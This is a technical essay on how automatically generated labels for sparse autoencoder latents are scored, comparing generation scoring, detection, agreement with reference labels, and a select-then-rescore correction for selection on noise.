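SIMD instructions, which make a processor apply one operation to several numbers at once, are a narrow topic within programming. For latent 6603, Δ is 0.86 + 1.00 = 1.86, close to the maximum. These are the most extreme cases out of 1,000 for each adapter, and Pepper and colleagues do not report Δ for a typical latent.

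For 17 of the 20 latents with the largest Δ, the label with the best hit rate came from a larger injection scale than the label with the best F1. The count was the same for both adapters, and latent 6603 is one of the exceptions. The median scales were 0.8 for detection and 2.1 for generation with the scalar affine adapter, and 2.1 and 4.45 with the low-rank version.

The form of the adapter suggests a reason. With injection scale s, the scalar affine adapter injects αsh + b. When s is small, the bias vector b dominates and the model tends to write a generic label like those in the training data, whereas the latent's direction h dominates when s is large. Pepper and colleagues checked this by training an adapter on labels in capital letters, a style that b could supply because all the labels shared it. At a scale of 0.5, all the adapter's labels were in capitals, but at 5.5 only 1.4% were.

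The best scale for generation is in the middle of the range. In the same experiment, the average hit rate rose from 13% at a scale of 0.5 to 43% at 2.1, then fell to 25% at 5.5, where some labels had degenerated into remarks about prepositions. The two methods diverged most on latents whose detection scores were highest at an even lower scale.

### Does the account explain the results?

Some independent evidence supports the idea of a core and a periphery. Paulo and colleagues compared labels based on a latent's strongest examples with labels based on examples from its full range of activations. Labels based on the strongest examples tended to be narrower and became less accurate as activations got weaker. For one latent, the strongest examples led to a label about buffers as things that separate or protect, which had a detection accuracy of 0.74. Examples from the full range led to a looser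 label that also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy, and its detection accuracy was 0.93.

A label can also be too broad to score well on detection. For a latent connected with food and leftovers, examples from the whole range produced a vague label about prepositions and possession, which scored 0.54, barely above chance. The label from the strongest examples scored 0.89.

He and colleagues give an example of generation scoring. Neuronpedia's label for a latent of Gemma-2-9B was about coding syntax and web development, and a text about HTML written from that label did not activate the latent. Their own label named the programming language Dart and some of its components, and a text written from it produced an activation of 135.5, above the recorded maximum of 80.6. This is a selected example, and they trained their explainer to produce labels with high peak activations, but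 it does show that a specific label can produce stronger activation than a broad one.

Pepper and colleagues' own results do not include this kind of evidence. They explain the disagreement in terms of strong and weak activation, but neither of their scores reflects strength. A hit is any activation above zero, and F1 treats all activating passages alike. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) shows that such scores can fail to separate labels that differ only in strength. It used 80 artificial features, each with a correct label and another that swapped the conditions for high and middling activation. A method that distinguished the two levels was much better at favouring the correct label than detection or fuzzing.

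A narrow label can therefore get the best generation score without describing the core, as long as it describes some group of texts that reliably activates the latent. In the "stop" example, "don't stop" and "won't stop" could activate the latent equally strongly, and different labels would still score best on the two tests. Pepper and colleagues could check their account by comparing activation strengths on the texts written from each label, since their scoring procedure already computes the activation at every token.

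The detection scores of the generation-preferred labels are a more serious difficulty. If a label names a latent's core, the judge should accept at least the stored passages that belong to the core. If these are a tenth of the activating passages and the judge accepts no others, precision is 1, recall is 0.1 and F1 is 0.18. The label about SIMD instructions has an F1 of 0.17, which is consistent with this. But eight of the ten generation-preferred labels that Pepper and colleagues published have an F1 of 0.00, which means the judge accepted essentially none of the activating passages. Either the stored passages contained nothing from the supposed core, the judge failed to apply the label, or the label does not describe the core.

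The last possibility is easy to imagine for latent 6603. If the latent were active on version numbers, for example, nearly any conversation about the release history of Windows would activate it, but stored passages about other software would not match the label. Both labels' scores would then result from version numbers, which neither label mentions.

The judge is more likely to have failed on labels such as "My existence or presence is", a sentence fragment that gives it no category to apply. A model writing a conversation can use the words as they stand. Other generation-preferred labels in the published list break off in the middle or read like dictionary entries, as one might expect at large injection scales. The tests may differ on these labels because the text is usable for generation but not for detection.

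The broad labels may have hit rates of zero because the latent is unreliable. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested the reliability of latents without using labels. They showed a language model passages that activate a latent, asked it for similar ones, and counted how often the latent was active on the new texts. Of 1,347 latents that seemed highly interpretable, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. The texts that failed to activate a latent were not obviously poor matches. In a blind comparison, people rated 79% of them as indistinguishable from the latent's real examples, compared with 83% of genuine examples.

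One known cause is that a more specific latent activates instead. A latent for mathematics may not activate on algebra because algebra has its own latent. A correct label for the mathematics latent would do well in detection, where the positive examples are all passages that activated it, but could do badly in generation. Tian and colleagues also mention that adding automated labels to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some of the labels were too general. A low hit rate can therefore come from either an unreliable latent or an overly broad label.

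Any list of extreme cases partly reflects luck. A label with a true hit rate of 20% has an 11% chance of no hits in ten texts, and one with a true rate of 90% has a 35% chance of ten hits. A latent with two such labels would show 0% and 100% about one time in 27, and ranking 1,000 latents by Δ brings such cases to the top. Pepper and colleagues rescored each selected label on fresh texts, but they used the new scores in the ranking, so luck in the second run also helped put latents on the list. The scores on the other test came from the first run only. The true gaps are therefore probably smaller than the published ones, but they are unlikely to be zero, because two labels with true rates of 50% would show 0% and 100% only about once in a million tries.

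Luck is also a poor explanation of the scale pattern. If each test were equally likely to favour the larger scale, at least 17 out of 20 would occur about once in 800 tries. But the ranking by Δ selects latents for which the adapter wrote one very general label and one very specific label, and such labels tend to come from different scales, so the proportion among the other 980 latents could be much closer to half.

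## Why not simply compare the generated label with the reference label?

Every latent in these datasets already has a reference label, so the easiest way to score a generated label is to check how closely it agrees with that reference. This requires no new texts, stored passages or activations. It works well for checking whether an explainer has learned from its training labels, but it is a poor test of whether the new labels are correct, because an explainer that avoids a mistake in the reference loses points.

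### Three measures of agreement

Cross-entropy is the adapter's training loss L, computed on latents held out from training. It measures only the probability of the reference label's exact wording and doesn't use a generated label. Suppose a latent responds to contracts, its reference label is "legal contracts", and each word is one token. Three explainers might assign these probabilities.

| Label the explainer would write | Probability of "legal" | Probability of "contracts" after "legal" | L |
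|---|---|---|---|
| "legal contracts" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| "binding agreements" | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.84 |
| "legal disputes" | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.50 |

"Binding agreements" is a correct paraphrase, but the explainer that would write it gets the worst loss because it puts most of its probability on a different first word from the reference label's. The explainer that would write "legal disputes" gets a better loss even though that label is wrong for the latent.

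A judge model can compare meanings instead. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, GPT-4.1-mini rates the similarity of the two labels from 1 to 5, which converts to a score between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.25. In the prompt's worked examples, "mentions of jazz musicians and concerts" gets a 4 when the reference is "references to music", and "mentions of dogs and cats" gets a 2 when the reference is about farm animals. By these standards, "binding agreements" should get a 4 or 5 and "legal disputes" something lower.

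An even simpler method is to ask a yes-or-no question about whether the labels match. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, fine-tuned language models to label latents and had Qwen3-30B decide whether each new label matched its reference. They call the percentage of matches Reference Agreement. The standard is lenient, since the judge answers yes if the labels mean the same thing, overlap strongly or have a strong direct association, or if one is a subset of the other. "Binding agreements" would pass, and "legal disputes" might. "The word 'stop'" and "the word 'stop' after 'don't'" would also count as a match, although generation scoring separates them sharply.

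Neither judge's input includes any text that activates the latent. The GPT-4.1-mini prompt begins with the question of whether the description accurately describes when the feature activates, but the judge can only compare the description with the reference label.

Pepper and colleagues compared their adapter forms by cross-entropy, but their results show that it tracks label quality only loosely. On a large SAE for Gemma-2-9B, the scalar affine adapter had the highest loss of the three main forms, at 2.008, and the version with a rank-64 term had the lowest, at 1.879. The order was reversed in generation scoring, where the scalar affine adapter had a hit rate of 38.9% and the rank-64 version had 32.8%. They also report that the injection scale with the lowest cross-entropy is often not the one with the best generation score.

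One reason is that the loss depends on style as well as meaning. For Llama Scope, adding the bias vector to an adapter that only rescales its input lowered the loss from 4.543 to 1.787. The bias is the same for every latent, so it can convey the usual style of labels but not what a particular latent represents, although it may also help the model read the injected direction. The experiment with labels in capital letters separates style from meaning more directly. The adapter trained on capitals reached a hit rate of 60.7%, compared with 61.8% for the standard one, but it would have scored far worse on cross-entropy against the ordinary labels.

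### A ceiling at the reference

A reference label matches itself perfectly, so it gets the maximum score on any similarity measure. If a share p of the references are correct and a correct label never matches a wrong reference, an explainer that is always right scores p, while one that reproduces every reference, including the wrong ones, scores 1.

Meng and colleagues' data show roughly how low p can be. They inspected 200 random latents from layer 31 of Gemma 3 27B. For 155 of them, the strongest examples shared no coherent pattern. Neuronpedia's label was accurate for 23 of the other 45, so a perfect explainer would score about 51% on those.

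For latent 41101, the reference label is a vague description of code snippets, while the adapter's labels are about event handlers. A strict judge would mark the adapter's labels down for differing from the reference. A lenient judge would accept them as a special case of the reference and rate the two equally. Neither score would reflect the large improvement in hit rate.

The ceiling also depends on which model wrote the references. He and colleagues compared Neuronpedia's default labels, written by GPT-4o-mini, with newer models' labels for the same latents. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, 21% of the sentences written from the default labels passed their strict activation threshold, compared with 40% for Claude Sonnet 4.5's labels and 39% for GPT-5's. At layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 34%, 56% and 54%. GPT-5's labels scored slightly below the default at one layer of Gemma-2-27B.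 But in most of these comparisons, an explainer that wrote the same labels as Claude or GPT-5 would produce better labels than the default and lose agreement wherever they differed from it.

### Agreement and simulation on the same labels

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* scored the same explainers both by having a judge compare their labels with reference labels and by simulation, which measures how well a label predicts activations. The explainers labeled Llama Scope decoder directions from Llama-3.1-8B, and the references were Neuronpedia's labels. The test set had 1,550 latents that the explainers had not seen in training, 50 from each of 31 layers.

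The researchers fine-tuned several models as explainers, including a version of Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B has longer activation vectors, so they used a projection to convert the 8B model's vectors to the 70B model's format. They initialized this projection either with random values or with values already trained to match the two models' activations.

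Two baselines need no fine-tuning. The nearest-neighbour baseline finds the training latent with the most similar direction and copies its label. The untrained baseline injects the vector into an ordinary model and keeps the best of five labels. All scores below are multiplied by 100.

| Source of the label | Judge rating | Simulation, latents | Simulation, whole activations | Simulation, activation differences |
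|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights trained | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 76.0 | 45.6 | 50.6 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, trained projection | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
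| Nearest neighbour, any layer | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Nearest neighbour, same layer | 53.9 | 29.4 | 40.7 | 28.6 |
| Untrained, Llama-3.1-8B | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |
| Untrained, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 40.4 | 36.4 | 43.5 | 20.1 |
| Reference labels | 100 | 43.3 | – | – |

The last two columns show how the explainers perform on vectors that aren't latents: complete activation vectors from web text, and differences between activations on pairs of prompts, such as one about Paris and one about Rome. These vectors have no reference labels, so agreement cannot be measured on them.

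On the judge's ratings alone, the best explainers look about three-quarters as good as the references, but in simulation they score level with the references or slightly higher. The study's paired t-tests compare each score with the best one in its column, and by that test the references' 43.3 is significantly below the LoRA explainer's 45.6. The margin is still small, at about two standard errors if one ignores the pairing, and some of it is probably luck because 45.6 is the highest of seven explainers' scores. Of the other six, three scored below the references and three scored above them by less than the LoRA explainer did. The published tests do not compare those last three with the references.

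The two measures also rank some methods differently. The nearest-neighbour baseline that searches all layers scores 18 points higher than the untrained baseline on the judge's ratings but 2.7 points lower on simulation. A copied label always has the style and typical vocabulary of a Neuronpedia label, even when it belongs to the wrong latent, which may be enough for partial credit from the judge. The best-of-five rule also helps the untrained baseline, so the reversal might disappear in an even comparison.

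### Is the judge or the reference at fault?

A low rating can come from a bad label, a bad judgement or a bad reference. To check the judge, the study grouped 200 pairs of reference and generated labels into 100 comparisons. In each, one person decided which of two generated labels was better, or called it a tie. The study reports 81.25% agreement between the person and the judge, but this figure includes partial credit. For example, if the person saw a tie and the judge's ratings differed by 0.25, the comparison counted as three-quarters correct. Exact agreement was 64%. The two had opposite preferences in only 3 comparisons, so in most disagreements only one of them saw a tie. The judge therefore seems adequate for averages over many latents but rather coarse for individual ones.

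The reference labels were a bigger problem. In a manual review of 100 generated labels that the judge had rated 0, the study attributed 43.5% of the zeros to noisy or incorrect reference labels, 11% to the judge, and 27% to genuine failures of the explainer. The remaining 18%, roughly, involved latents active on fewer than one token in 100,000, which leaves too few examples to tell what they represent. The study classes these as excusable explainer errors, and including them raises the explainer's share to 45%.

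One of the latents responds to phrases such as "rather than". Neuronpedia's label was "technical terms and phrases related to computational or algorithmic processes". The explainer's label, "phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts in ideas or concepts", is correct but received a 0.

The explainer's developers did this review, so they may have judged the explainer generously. The result does fit the older check of Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma 2B. Both looked only at disagreements. If the explainer had learned to reproduce a wrong reference label, the match would have received a high rating and the review would have missed the error.

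A replication on Gemma-2-9B shows why agreement scores from different datasets are hard to compare. The explainer based on Gemma-2-9B averaged 43 on the judge's scale and the instruction-tuned version 57, against 76 and 77 for the corresponding Llama models. Llama-3.1-8B scored 34 as an explainer of Gemma, while the nearest-neighbour baselines scored 32 to 33 and the untrained baseline 24. The lower Gemma scores could mean that the explainers are worse or that the reference labels are noisier. Simulation scores for the references could have helped to show which, but the replication used only the judge.

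### Filtering the references

Meng and colleagues tried to solve the problem by removing unreliable references before training and testing. They again used Qwen3-30B, this time giving it up to 12 of the latent's strongest passages as evidence, with the most active token marked in each. The model rates from 1 to 5 how consistent the marked tokens are and how specific the reference label is. It also judges which passages the label fits. After a looser first round, a latent qualifies for training if both ratings are at least 4 and the label fits at least seven of eight passages. A stricter "gold" standard requires both ratings to be 5. A manual check of 50 surviving pairs found them generally sound.

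Meng and colleagues use Gemma 3 models with 1, 4 and 27 billion parameters as explainers. During the prompt, they add the latent's decoder direction to the model's activations at the layer the latent came from, and they fine-tune only the later layers. They used three test sets for each SAE: 1,000 latents that met the training standard, 1,000 that met the gold standard, and 200 gold latents with low dictionary indices, which the SAE's training prioritises. With 12,000 training labels per explainer, Reference Agreement was as follows.

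| Model | Layer | Training standard | Gold | Gold, low-numbered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 7 | 19.6% | 14.6% | 33.0% |
| 1B | 13 | 18.7% | 17.1% | 27.0% |
| 1B | 17 | 8.9% | 8.6% | 14.5% |
| 1B | 22 | 3.9% | 4.2% | 7.0% |
| 4B | 9 | 32.9% | 35.2% | 51.5% |
| 4B | 17 | 29.4% | 30.4% | 44.5% |
| 4B | 22 | 21.9% | 20.6% | 27.5% |
| 4B | 29 | 11.2% | 10.0% | 15.0% |
| 27B | 16 | 48.1% | 49.2% | 80.5% |
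| 27B | 31 | 39.4% | 39.6% | 62.0% |
| 27B | 40 | 40.3% | 37.1% | 55.5% |
| 27B | 53 | 24.5% | 20.2% | 46.0% |

With 48,000 training labels, the best explainer (27B, layer 16) reached 52.3%, 56.1% and 80.5%. The same model without fine-tuning scored between 1.2% and 2.5%, so the judge does not accept labels indiscriminately.

Agreement rises with model size and generally falls at later layers. Meng and colleagues suggest that larger models have more capacity and that early injection leaves more layers to process the vector. They add that each row uses a different SAE, so differences between the latents may account for part of both trends. Another of their results shows how large the effect of switching SAEs can be. They applied the best explainer, without changing it, to a smaller SAE from the same layer that it had never seen in training. Agreement rose to 64.4% on the training standard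 and 65.9% on gold, but fell to 56.5% on the low-numbered latents.

Filtering makes disagreement between the generated and reference labels more informative. The best explainer fails on 44% of gold latents even under such a lenient standard. Bad references are no longer the obvious explanation, and the explainer probably causes most of these failures.

But the filter removes most of the dictionary. At layer 31, too few latents qualified for a training set of 24,000, so at most about a tenth of the 262,000 latents can have passed. At layer 16, at least 19% passed. The filter drops latents with no clear pattern in their strongest examples and latents with vague or wrong references. Latent 41101 would probably fail because its label is vague. The filter therefore makes the reference labels more reliable by removing the latents where a generated label has the most room to improve on its reference.

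The filter's instructions also favour a property of the marked token over the topic of the passage, which may exclude latents that are active on punctuation but store information about the preceding text. Because the filter uses only the strongest passages, a reference that ignores a latent's weaker activations can still pass. The same Qwen model filters the references and judges the matches, so a misreading at the first step could recur at the second.

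Meng and colleagues state that Reference Agreement "does not establish the absolute correctness of generated explanations." Their examples include latents for which the reference looks like the weaker label. One is always most active on the word "forever". Neuronpedia describes it as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while their explainer's label is "forever". Another is always most active on "sometimes", and Neuronpedia describes it as "introduces contingencies". In such cases, Reference Agreement can at best record a match.

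### When agreement is the right measure

Comparing the two labels is a sound test when the reference is known to be correct. Singh and colleagues built artificial functions with known correct explanations, and the researcher chose the topic for a contrastive topic vector. Pepper and colleagues also filtered out topics whose descriptions contradicted one another. This removed only 0.7% of them, compared with the 90% or more that Meng and colleagues' filter discarded at layer 31.

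The judge is also useful for comparing versions of the same explainer on the same latents, since wrong references lower all their scores similarly. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* used it to measure how much training data an explainer needs. With 1,024 labels per layer, 0.8% of the full set, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% of its final rating and Qwen3-8B reached 35%. Cross-entropy has a similar use during training, where, without generating any text, it showed that the full-rank adapter was overfitting.

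## Did the trained explainer beat its reference labels?

The trained adapter beat its reference labels on most of the tests, but by about half as much as the best-known figures suggest. In the abstract of the central study, the adapter's labels for the 70B model reach 70% in generation scoring and the reference labels reach 50%. However, the adapter's score is based on a choice of six labels for each latent, while the reference score is based on only one. With a choice of six wordings, the reference labels reach 60%. The adapter's lead is smaller on the 8B model, and it has no lead on Gemma-2-9B.

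### Six candidates for each latent

Because the best injection scale varies from latent to latent, Pepper and colleagues let every method supply six candidate labels per latent. They start from a grid of twelve scales between 0.1 and 23.3, each about 1.6 times the one before, and use a trial run on a small subset to choose six neighbouring scales for each adapter and dataset. At 70B, the chosen scales ranged from 0.5 to 5.5 for the scalar affine adapter and from 0.8 to 8.9 for the version with a low-rank term. The grid contains only seven sets of six neighbouring scales, so chance could do little to inflate the results at this step. The important choice comes afterwards, when the highest-scoring of the six labels is kept for each latent.

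A reference label has no injection scale to vary, so the study uses two baselines. One repeats the reference label six times, and the other combines it with five paraphrases from a language model. The results below are for 1,000 held-out latents of Goodfire's SAE for the 70B model.

| Source of the six candidates | Hit rate | Detection F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar affine plus low rank | 69.7% ± 1.3 | 0.747 ± 0.007 |
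| Scalar affine | 66.8% ± 1.3 | 0.760 ± 0.007 |
| Reference plus five paraphrases | 60.4% ± 1.4 | 0.701 ± 0.008 |
| Reference repeated six times | 50.0% ± 1.4 | 0.673 ± 0.008 |
| Untrained baseline | 48.1% ± 1.5 | 0.538 ± 0.011 |

The figures after the ± signs are standard errors, which estimate how much each average would vary across different samples of latents. They do not include variation between training runs, so a second adapter trained on the same data might score a little differently.

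Both adapters beat both versions of the reference labels on F1 and hit rate. The smallest leads, 0.046 in F1 and 6.4 points in hit rate, are more than three standard errors. The 70% in the abstract is the score of the adapter with the low-rank term. The scalar affine adapter scored 66.8%, but a reader could easily attribute the 70% to it, because the same sentence of the abstract begins by saying that an adapter with just one more parameter than the vector has entries "suffices".

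### How much of the gap comes from having a choice

Replacing six copies of the reference label with six wordings of it raised the hit rate from 50.0% to 60.4%. Paraphrasing adds no new information about the latent, but some wordings happen to lead the model to write more suitable conversations. This 10.4-point gain is slightly more than half of the 19.7-point gap between the reference label and the best adapter. The adapter still leads by 9.3 points when both sides have six different candidates.

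The untrained baseline also indicates how much it helps to choose among several attempts. With six attempts per latent, it reached 48.1%, almost matching the reference labels, which had one attempt each, even though many of its labels were as far off as "a small hill or mound of earth". On detection, where its F1 is 0.538, six attempts were not enough to match the reference labels.

Six paraphrases also vary less than labels generated at six injection scales. The paraphrases are supposed to mean the same thing, so if the reference label is wrong or too vague, all six are likely to have the same problem. No faithful paraphrase of "The assistant should complete a code snippet" will mention event handlers. The adapter's labels range from general to very specific as the scale increases. A stricter baseline would run the original labelling pipeline six times on different activating passages and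 keep the best result. Pepper and colleagues did not include this baseline, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 9.3 points comes from better explanations and how much from a wider range of guesses.

### Selection on noise

Keeping the best of six scores also biases the result upward, even when all six labels are the same. Suppose a label has a true hit rate of 50%, meaning that half of all the texts a model might write from it would activate the latent. A test on ten texts will usually produce between three and seven hits. If someone tests six copies of the label on ten texts each and keeps only the highest score, that score will usually be six, seven or eight hits.

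The expected size of the error is easy to calculate. Let F(k) be the probability that one copy gets at most k hits out of ten. The probability that all six copies get at most k hits is F(k)⁶, so

expected best score = (1/10) Σ (1 − F(k)⁶), summed over k = 0, 1, …, 9.

For a true hit rate of 50%, this gives 70%. Other true rates give the following results.

| True hit rate | Expected best score of six identical labels |
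|---|---|
| 10% | 23% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 50% | 70% |
| 70% | 87% |
| 90% | 99% |

This is selection on noise. The score is chosen partly because it was lucky, so it overstates the label's quality. The bias is zero for a label that always or never activates the latent, and close to 20 points for labels in the middle of the range. If one method's six candidates all have middling hit rates, and another's are either clearly right or clearly wrong, the first method gains more from luck. The bias can therefore change the difference between two methods as well as their scores.

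### Select-then-rescore

The revised paper removes this bias by scoring twice. Each candidate ℓ first gets a score HR₁(ℓ) from one set of texts. The procedure then keeps the candidate with the highest score,

ℓ* = the ℓ with the largest HR₁(ℓ),

and has the model write new texts from ℓ*, with a different random seed. The reported result is HR₂(ℓ*), the hit rate on the new texts. HR₁ plays no further part.

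Suppose the six copies get 5, 7, 4, 6, 5 and 3 hits. The procedure selects the second copy, which got seven hits by luck. On fresh texts, that copy is no luckier than the others, so it averages five hits. In general, the luck in the second run is independent of the luck that decided the choice, so the expected value of HR₂(ℓ*) is the selected label's true hit rate. For the baseline with six copies, it makes no difference which copy is selected, so the 50.0% in the 70B model's results is the average hit rate of a reference label.

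The choice of candidate can still be wrong. If two candidates have true hit rates of 60% and 50%, the worse one will get more hits out of ten about a quarter of the time. The rescored result then tends to be lower than the better candidate's true hit rate. It is still the right number to report, because anyone who uses the method will sometimes pick the worse candidate too.

Coverage comes from the first run, without this second step, so a latent counts as covered if any one of its sixty texts is a hit. At 70B, the two adapters covered 82% to 83% of latents, compared with 79.8% for the paraphrases, 71.5% for the repeated reference label and 61.9% for the untrained baseline. Pepper and colleagues describe the adapter's coverage as the share of latents that receive "at least one accurate label", which is generous because a poor label can also produce a hit. The reference label for latent 41101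 had a hit rate of 2%, and with six copies of a label at that rate, the latent would still count as covered about 70% of the time.

### The smaller models

At the 8B scale, the study tested each adapter on latents from both Goodfire's SAE and Llama Scope, regardless of which one had supplied its training labels. It also tested adapters trained only on the Wikipedia topic vectors.

| Source of the six candidates | Llama Scope: hit rate | Llama Scope: coverage | Llama Scope: detection F1 | Goodfire: hit rate | Goodfire: coverage |
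|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Llama Scope, scalar affine plus low rank | 44.6% ± 0.8 | 68.6% ± 0.8 | 0.722 ± 0.003 | 42.1% ± 0.6 | 76.1% ± 0.6 |
| Trained on Llama Scope, scalar affine | 46.1% ± 0.8 | 67.8% ± 0.8 | 0.706 ± 0.003 | 52.1% ± 0.6 | 83.9% ± 0.5 |
| Trained on Goodfire, scalar affine plus low rank | 43.6% ± 0.8 | 62.5% ± 0.9 | 0.677 ± 0.003 | 55.2% ± 0.6 | 87.4% ± 0.5 |
| Trained on Goodfire, scalar affine | 47.6% ± 0.8 | 67.1% ± 0.8 | 0.677 ± 0.003 | 59.2% ± 0.6 | 87.7% ± 0.5 |
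| Trained on topics, full rank | 22.1% ± 0.7 | 36.1% ± 0.8 | 0.362 ± 0.004 | 32.0% ± 0.6 | 60.7% ± 0.7 |
| Trained on topics, scalar affine | 39.3% ± 0.8 | 56.4% ± 0.9 | 0.519 ± 0.004 | 47.0% ± 0.6 | 74.0% ± 0.7 |
| Untrained baseline | 30.1% ± 0.7 | 48.8% ± 0.9 | 0.577 ± 0.004 | 36.4% ± 0.6 | 69.1% ± 0.7 |
| Reference repeated six times | 36.6% ± 0.7 | 65.5% ± 0.8 | 0.722 ± 0.003 | 50.8% ± 0.6 | 87.2% ± 0.5 |
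| Reference plus five paraphrases | 41.1% ± 0.7 | 67.8% ± 0.8 | 0.712 ± 0.003 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 89.5% ± 0.5 |

The scalar affine adapter trained on Goodfire's labels has the best hit rate on both sets of latents, beating the paraphrases by 3.1 points on Goodfire's latents and 6.5 on Llama Scope's. The advantage is less secure than at 70B because it depends on the form of the adapter. The version with a low-rank term, which had the best hit rate at 70B, scored 55.2% on Goodfire's latents, slightly below the paraphrases. Having several wordings to choose from again accounts for much of the best adapter's lead over the plain reference label, with 5.3 of the 8.4 points on Goodfire's latents and 4.5 of the 11.0 on Llama Scope's.

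The adapters have no advantage in coverage at 8B. The best adapter ties with the paraphrases on Llama Scope, and the paraphrases lead by a small but statistically significant margin on Goodfire's latents.

The detection results, which exist only for Llama Scope at this size, are also a draw. The best adapter and the repeated reference label both have an F1 of 0.722, and Pepper and colleagues say that the adapter "matches, but does not exceed" the strongest baseline. The adapter with the highest hit rate does clearly worse on detection, at 0.677. The adapter that ties on detection has a lower hit rate, 44.6%, which is still 3.5 points above the paraphrases. It was trained on Llama Scope's own labels and has the best claim to matching or beating the references on both kinds of test.

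The paraphrases have a lower detection score than the repeated reference label, even though their set of six includes the original, probably because the first scoring run was too noisy to identify the best wording. If most of the paraphrases are slightly worse than the original, one of them can still be selected because of a lucky first score, and its fresh score will then tend to be below the original's. Without rescoring, that luck would have inflated the paraphrases' score.

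The full-rank adapter trained on topics was the worst explainer of SAE latents, with hit rates below the untrained baseline. Its failure provides some evidence about how common chance hits are. On Goodfire's SAE, 39% of the latents were inactive on all sixty conversations generated from its labels, as were 64% on Llama Scope. A latent with a 5% chance of activating on an unrelated text would miss sixty in a row less than one time in twenty. Chance hits are therefore probably rare for a large minority of Goodfire's latents and most of Llama Scope's, and contribute little to the hit rates of better labels on those latents. The results are weaker evidence about the other latents.

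For Gemma-2-9B, the best adapter, again the scalar affine one, did not beat the references. Its hit rate was 38.9%, compared with 39.1% for the reference label and its paraphrases. The adapter therefore clearly beat the references in generation scoring only for the Llama models, with the widest margin for the largest model. Pepper and colleagues present the 70B result as evidence that self-interpretation improves with model size, but the 8B and 70B comparisons also differ in the SAE, the layer and the reference labels.

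### Two versions of the headline figure

For the 70B model, the first version of the paper gave 71% for the adapter and 63% for the reference labels, while the revised abstract gives 70% and 50%. The adapter's lead thus grew from 8 points to 20, apparently because of a more careful analysis. The earlier numbers remain in the abstract of *Self-Interpretable Concept Representations*, a version by Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues for the ICLR 2026 conference that describes the same experiments.

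The earlier version reported the best of six scores without a second run, so its figures include selection on noise. The revised abstract also uses a different baseline. The 63% was for the reference label plus five paraphrases, which score 60.4% after rescoring, while the 50% is for the reference label alone. Against the same baseline, the adapter's lead went from about 8 points to 9.3. The evidence that the adapter is better therefore hardly changed, and most of the apparent improvement comes from using a weaker baseline.

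The effect of rescoring alone is visible wherever both versions of a figure are available.

| Model and source of the labels | Best of six, no rescoring | Select-then-rescore |
|---|---|---|
| 70B, adapter | 71% | 69.7% |
| 70B, reference plus five paraphrases | 63% | 60.4% |
| 8B, adapter trained on labels in capitals | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Gemma, scalar affine adapter | 42.5% | 38.9% |
| Gemma, scalar affine plus low rank | 36.7% | 32.8% |
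| Gemma, reference plus five paraphrases | 43.2% | 39.1% |

The earlier figure for the standard adapter on Goodfire's 8B latents was 62.8%. The revised figures are 61.8% on a sample of 1,000 latents and 59.2% on all 4,541 held-out latents.

Every score fell by one to four points on rescoring, as expected if luck had inflated them all. These drops are much smaller than the 20 points that six identical labels with a true hit rate of 50% would gain from luck, probably because many labels have true hit rates close to 0 or 100%, which leaves little room for luck. At 70B the paraphrases lost about twice as much as the adapter, but on Gemma the three losses were nearly equal. Rescoring did not reverse any of these comparisons. On Gemma, the paraphrases were already slightly ahead before rescoring.

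### Labels from the same source

In their online summary, Pepper and colleagues write that the adapter "outperforms the labels it was trained on". The experiments did not test exactly this, because the adapter was trained on one part of a labelled dataset and then outscored the labels of held-out latents in another part. The labels in both parts came from the same pipeline and should be about equally good, so the summary's wording is not far wrong. Testing on held-out latents is also more useful than testing on the training latents, because the adapter cannot have memorised and reworded the reference labels it is compared with.

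The adapter with the best hit rate on Llama Scope's latents was trained without any of Llama Scope's labels. The reference labels it beat came from a different pipeline than its training labels, so the result may partly reflect a difference between the two sets. Pepper and colleagues suggest that Goodfire's labels may be better, or better suited to an instruction-tuned model. The scalar affine adapter trained on Llama Scope's labels reached 52.1% on Goodfire's latents, just above the plain reference label's 50.8% but below the paraphrases' 56.1%.

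The reference label could also be better for many latents even though the trained explainer scores higher on average. Pepper and colleagues are more careful about this in the paper's ICML 2026 lay summary, where they say that the model's descriptions are "sometimes" more accurate than the ones used in training.

### Choosing the label requires the SAE

The hit rate and F1 in a single row of the results come from separately chosen labels, because the best label for generation scoring is often not the best one for detection. The repeated reference label, however, is the same for both measures. At 70B, the adapter with the low-rank term has a hit rate of 69.7% and an F1 of 0.747, but no single set of its labels may achieve both. Requiring one label per latent would lower at least one of these scores, but the study does not include that comparison, so the size of the drop is unknown.

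Pepper and colleagues see the range of candidates as an advantage because a user can pick the label that suits a particular purpose. Writing the labels requires only the adapter, the vector and the language model, but choosing between them as the experiments did requires more. To find which of the six has the best hit rate, the user needs sixty new conversations and an SAE to check whether the latent is active in them. Selecting by detection F1 requires stored passages with known activations.

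This matters most for vectors that are not SAE latents, such as a full activation vector from the middle of a conversation. Users can't check the labels for such a vector against the activity of a single latent, so they have to settle for one injection scale or read all the candidates and guess.

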